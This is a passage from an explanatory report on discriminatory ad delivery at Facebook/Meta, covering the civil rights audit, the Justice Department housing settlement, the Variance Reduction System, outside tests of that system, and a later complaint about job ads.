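Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, did not address the individual ads. He said that Facebook had "gone above and beyond others" in restricting targeting, and that an advertiser determined to discriminate could do so in any medium. Facebook could fairly make the first claim, but Dolese, the Council and the researchers were not determined to discriminate, so the second did not apply to their ads.

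The plaintiffs' lawyers had evidently understood the gap when they signed the settlement. Galen Sherwin of the ACLU called the findings "unfortunate but not unexpected" and said that the settlement had dealt with the most overt forms of targeting. Peter Romer-Friedman of Outten & Golden said he had feared that employers, "in good or bad faith", would upload unbalanced lists.

"We're not accusing Facebook of being in violation of the settlement," Alan Mislove, one of the Northeastern authors, said in Northeastern University's *Facebook’s ad delivery system still discriminates by race, gender, age*, and the paper makes the same point. The researchers did not doubt that Facebook had removed the fields it had promised to remove.

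The settlement had also stopped well-meaning advertisers from correcting a skew in the most direct way, by buying separate ads for men and women. Mislove called this "an unintended consequence" and told ProPublica that Facebook gave advertisers no way to ask for a balanced audience. There was a good reason for the ban, since employers could use the same option to avoid women. But it left only Facebook able to correct the balance directly, and the settlement did not require Facebook to do so.

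## Did the civil rights audit or later enforcement deal with ad delivery?

Facebook was undergoing a civil rights audit while the 2019 settlements were being worked out. Yu and Rieke had counted the audit among the company's "small steps". The auditors eventually cited Upturn's research and criticized Facebook for moving too slowly on ad delivery, but they never obtained a specific promise to change it. Facebook made that promise in June 2022, when it settled a housing discrimination case with the Justice Department.

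### An audit by consultation

Civil rights groups and members of Congress had called for the audit, and Laura Murphy began leading it in May 2018 at Facebook's request. She had spent more than 20 years at the ACLU. Megan Cacace, a partner at the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, led the lawyers who worked with Murphy. Over two years they consulted more than 100 organizations.

The audit was closer to a long negotiation than an inspection of records. In their final report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, Murphy and Cacace (2020) recalled that advocates had favored it as "a collaborative and less adversarial mechanism" for changing the company. The auditors gathered complaints, questioned Facebook's staff and pressed for reforms. Facebook had not at first agreed to publish the results, and Murphy credited pressure from advocates for changing that.

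The method worked reasonably well for written policies. At the auditors' urging, for example, Facebook broadened its ban on posts that mislead or threaten voters. The method was less suited to assessing an algorithm, which requires measuring its effects. The final report's chapters on advertising and algorithms rely heavily on what Facebook "states" or "reports", and they contain no test of ad delivery and no internal figures on who saw which ads.

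### The reports of 2018 and 2019

Murphy published her first report, *Update on Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, on December 18, 2018, a month after Upturn filed its brief in *Onuoha*. Most of it was about that year's elections. She listed eight concerns that advocates had raised with her, including discriminatory ad targeting and the fairness of artificial intelligence, but she did not mention ad delivery. She reported that Facebook had removed 5,000 more targeting options in August and now required all US advertisers to certify that they would not discriminate. She acknowledged that many of the year's changes had "evolved on a separate track" from the audit. Facebook had also set up a team to study algorithmic fairness, a subject she described as "at the very beginning with no simple solutions".

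By June 30, 2019, the date of the second audit report, Facebook had settled the five discrimination actions and Upturn's staff had helped publish the April delivery experiments. In *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, Murphy and Cacace (2019) explained the new targeting limits at length but gave ad delivery a short paragraph. They wrote that civil rights groups had highlighted a study that "argues that Facebook's ad delivery system may steer ads" even when advertisers choose no targeting options. They linked to the April experiments but did not name the researchers or Upturn, or say whether they found the evidence convincing. This was very cautious, given that Facebook had not publicly disputed the findings.

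Facebook promised to keep reviewing its advertising processes, "including ad delivery", and to seek feedback from civil rights groups. The auditors set no deadline and recommended no particular change to delivery. They noted that HUD was pursuing a case over both targeting and delivery. That case may explain some of the vagueness, since Facebook had good reason not to concede anything about delivery in a public report while fighting the charge.

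### The final report

The third report came out on July 8, 2020. In chapter five, Murphy and Cacace confirmed that Facebook had introduced the restricted route for buying ads and the public page of housing ads. Some promises were behind schedule. Facebook had said in 2019 that key staff would receive fair housing training within a year, but it now expected the training to be ready in early 2021.

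This time the auditors were much clearer about delivery. They wrote that most of the 2019 changes dealt with targeting, the "front end" of advertising, and that advocates were still worried about delivery, the "back end". They also noted that Facebook had made no specific commitments on delivery in the previous report. It had agreed only to study algorithms with outside experts, as the settlement required. In the year since, it had held workshops called "Design Jams" and roundtables with groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

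The auditors now named Upturn, citing the December 2019 study of Special Ad Audiences. They wrote that the civil rights community saw "the most recent Upturn study" as a further indication that its concerns about biased results "may be well-placed". The auditors were still reporting the community's opinion of the evidence and not quite giving their own. The study was also an odd choice, because it mainly tested a tool for building audiences. The April experiments were more direct evidence on delivery, but neither chapter five nor the chapter on algorithms cites them.

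Murphy and Cacace called Facebook's meetings with experts "generally positive" but said they did not match the urgency civil rights groups felt. Their one recommendation specific to this work was that Facebook consult experts in discrimination law, including fair housing, lending and employment.

Facebook explained its pace by saying that measuring bias usually requires data on sensitive traits. To find out whether an ad skews by race, the company would have to ask users for their race or estimate it, and either could intrude on their privacy. Experts also disagreed about which measure of fairness to use. The auditors took these difficulties seriously but answered that a consensus "may never come" and that Facebook already had a responsibility to prevent unfair effects. They could have added that Facebook was already telling advertisers the age and gender of the people who saw each ad, so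 missing data couldn't explain why it had not dealt with skews by age and gender.

Chapter six describes Facebook's work on algorithms in general. Facebook's main tool was the Fairness Flow, which helped teams look for gaps in a model's training data and differences in its accuracy across groups. Facebook gave two examples of its use, neither involving advertising. One team had used the guidelines that accompanied the tool to improve a video-calling camera that tracked people of certain skin tones or genders less well. Another had used the tool during India's 2019 elections to check a model that flagged political content. Use of the tool was voluntary, and the auditors could not judge how well it or Facebook's other pilot programs worked, partly because they had not received full details.

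The auditors recommended that Facebook make such checks mandatory across the company, regularly test the models it already used, and train every team that built them. This was sensible advice, but a check on accuracy can miss skewed delivery completely. In the invented auction for a job ad, 75% of the showings would go to men even if the predicted click rates were exactly right for both groups. To catch this skew, Facebook would have to examine who actually sees the ads. In 2019, Yu and Rieke had asked Facebook to publish totals showing who saw its ads, but the auditors did not repeat the request in either chapter.

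Ad delivery was also competing for attention with a more public dispute over political speech. In May 2020 Facebook had left up three posts by President Trump that the auditors believed broke its rules on violence and voter suppression, and some civil rights groups were organizing an advertising boycott. Murphy devoted much of her introduction to political speech. She included algorithmic bias there in a list of areas where the auditors had wanted more, with a call for "more concrete action and specific commitments".

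### The federal housing case

HUD, which had the legal power that the auditors lacked, accused Facebook in its charge of March 28, 2019 of discriminating through ad delivery as well as targeting. HUD (2019) alleged that Facebook grouped users by traits and behavior unrelated to housing and presumed that each group shared an interest or lack of interest in housing ads. This could recreate groups defined by race or another protected trait, HUD said, with the same effect as if an advertiser had deliberately excluded people.

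Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" of this, but a spokesperson told ProPublica that the company had declined to give the agency data on who was seeing ads, citing privacy.

The case led to three years of talks. The Justice Department, which represents HUD in federal court, sued Meta on June 21, 2022, and announced a settlement the same day. The suit was the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the audience that saw a housing ad more closely match the mix of people eligible to see it.

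### How the VRS works

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the system and report the first independent tests of it. The VRS compares two ratios for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads, of any kind, that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the showings of one particular ad. The gap between them is the variance:

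variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and 75% of an ad's showings go to men, the variance is ½ × (25% + 25%) = 25%. To remove it, Meta would have to move a quarter of all the ad's showings from men to women.

Meta calculates variance separately for gender and for race. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes. This settled in practice the question about sensitive data that Meta had raised with the auditors. While an ad is running, the VRS repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce it. The software that adjusts the bids does not receive anyone's race or gender. It uses a numerical summary of each user, and has learned from past ads which adjustments tend to reduce the variance. The method can work only if that summary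 contains proxies for race and gender, so Meta is correcting the skew with the same kind of information that can cause it.

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed that only a set share of housing ads must stay within each limit.

| Size of ad | Gender variance within 10% | Gender variance within 5% | Race variance within 10% | Race variance within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 showings or more | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
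| 1,000 showings or more | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

Every four months an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta has met these targets. Meta proposed and pays the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals Meta supplies, has no direct access to Meta's internal data and runs no test ads.

In a January 2023 statement quoted by TipRanks, Meta's vice president of civil rights, Roy Austin Jr., said that the VRS followed "more than a year of collaboration" with the department and would "help advance the equitable distribution of ads". He also said that Meta would extend the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

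### What the targets miss

The targets are based on how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it, and there is no minimum for either number. Suppose an ad has an eligible ratio of 50% for each gender, and that without the VRS it is shown once each to 7,500 men and 2,500 women. The table shows three hypothetical ways to reduce its variance to zero.

| Outcome | Showings (men / women) | People reached (men / women) | Variance |
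|---|---|---|---|
| Without the VRS | 7,500 / 2,500 | 7,500 / 2,500 | 25% |
| Fewer showings to men | 2,500 / 2,500 | 2,500 / 2,500 | 0% |
| Each woman sees the ad twice | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 2,500 | 0% |
| More women see the ad | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 0% |

Only the last outcome gives more women a chance at the home. The settlement allows "leveling down", which means showing the ad to fewer men without showing it to more women.

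Imana and colleagues tested the VRS in practice by running 36 pairs of identical ads in North Carolina, each with a budget of $20. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched on the VRS, and left the other unlabeled. None of the ads was for housing, because an undeclared housing ad would have broken Meta's rules.

The VRS did what the settlement required. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance was above 10% without it and below 10% with it. Gender variance was mostly low even without the VRS. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that used the VRS. This makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been, but it is unlikely to account for such a consistent change.

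But ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. The researchers looked more closely at a hair product ad that Meta tended to show to Black women. In four of six comparisons, switching on the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups, including the group it was supposed to help. This is evidence of leveling down, although it comes from a single ad, and the paired ads went to separate audiences where competition from other advertisers may have differed.

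The researchers found that the loss of reach was avoidable, though some loss might be worth accepting for a fairer distribution. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Together, these campaigns generally reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign with the VRS. A landlord can't do this because the 2019 settlement bans targeting by gender, but Meta could do it for landlords. The researchers caution that equal budgets don't guarantee that the ad is shown equally often to each group.

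The researchers also found a possible loophole in the targets, which give an ad with 1,000 showings the same weight as one with a million. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the most-shown 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers did not find that Meta was doing this.

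Upturn turned the study into a guide for advocates and enforcement agencies, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025). Mitra Ebadolahi, whose feedback the researchers acknowledge, set out minimum standards for fair delivery and concluded that the VRS "falls short". She called for a system that counts people, covers large ads as well as small ones and avoids leveling down. She also wanted it to cover traits other than race and gender, such as disability, and ads for insurance, education and health care.

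Her criticisms of the settlement's terms are sound, but the guide is one-sided. It leaves out the finding that the VRS reduced variance in the tests, which an agency would need to know before deciding whether to repair or replace the system. The guide is also based on the study, so it adds no separate evidence.

The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. The settlement does not require Meta to run the VRS after that term ends, so unless the parties or the court extended the settlement, Meta has since been free to weaken the VRS or turn it off.

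### Job ads

Meta never had that obligation for job ads. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as a job ad or a credit ad, the VRS changed who saw it much less than it did under the housing label. Black users received 60% to 65% of the showings without the VRS, 55% to 60% with either the job or credit label, and about 43% to 44% with the housing label. This was only one ad, tested on three audiences, but it suggests Meta's voluntary version was considerably weaker than the court-enforceable one.

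Upturn had already challenged Meta over job ads. On December 1, 2022, Ebadolahi and the lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman filed a charge with the EEOC for Real Women in Trucking, a nonprofit that advocates for women truck drivers. They accused Meta of steering job ads away from women and older people whom employers had been willing to reach. According to Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022), the charge listed about 80 real ads with skewed audiences. The audience for one ad for truck drivers in North Carolina was 5% female and 11% aged 55 or older. Romer-Friedman said that women made up 54% of Facebook users interested in job hunting and people aged 55 or older 28%.

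Like the ads ProPublica found in 2019, these came from real advertisers. The comparison is rough, however, because people looking for any job differ from the audience an employer selected for a trucking job. The age figures are especially hard to interpret because the group also alleged that Meta still let employers exclude older workers, as Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022) reports. Some of the age gap may have come from targeting.

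Meta said it was reviewing the complaint and called fairness in ads "an industrywide challenge", according to Claims Journal's *Facebook Job Ads Illegally Discriminate, Female Truckers Say* (2022). The charge was still pending a year later, when lawyers from the AARP Foundation (2023), the charitable arm of the advocacy group for older Americans, joined the case.
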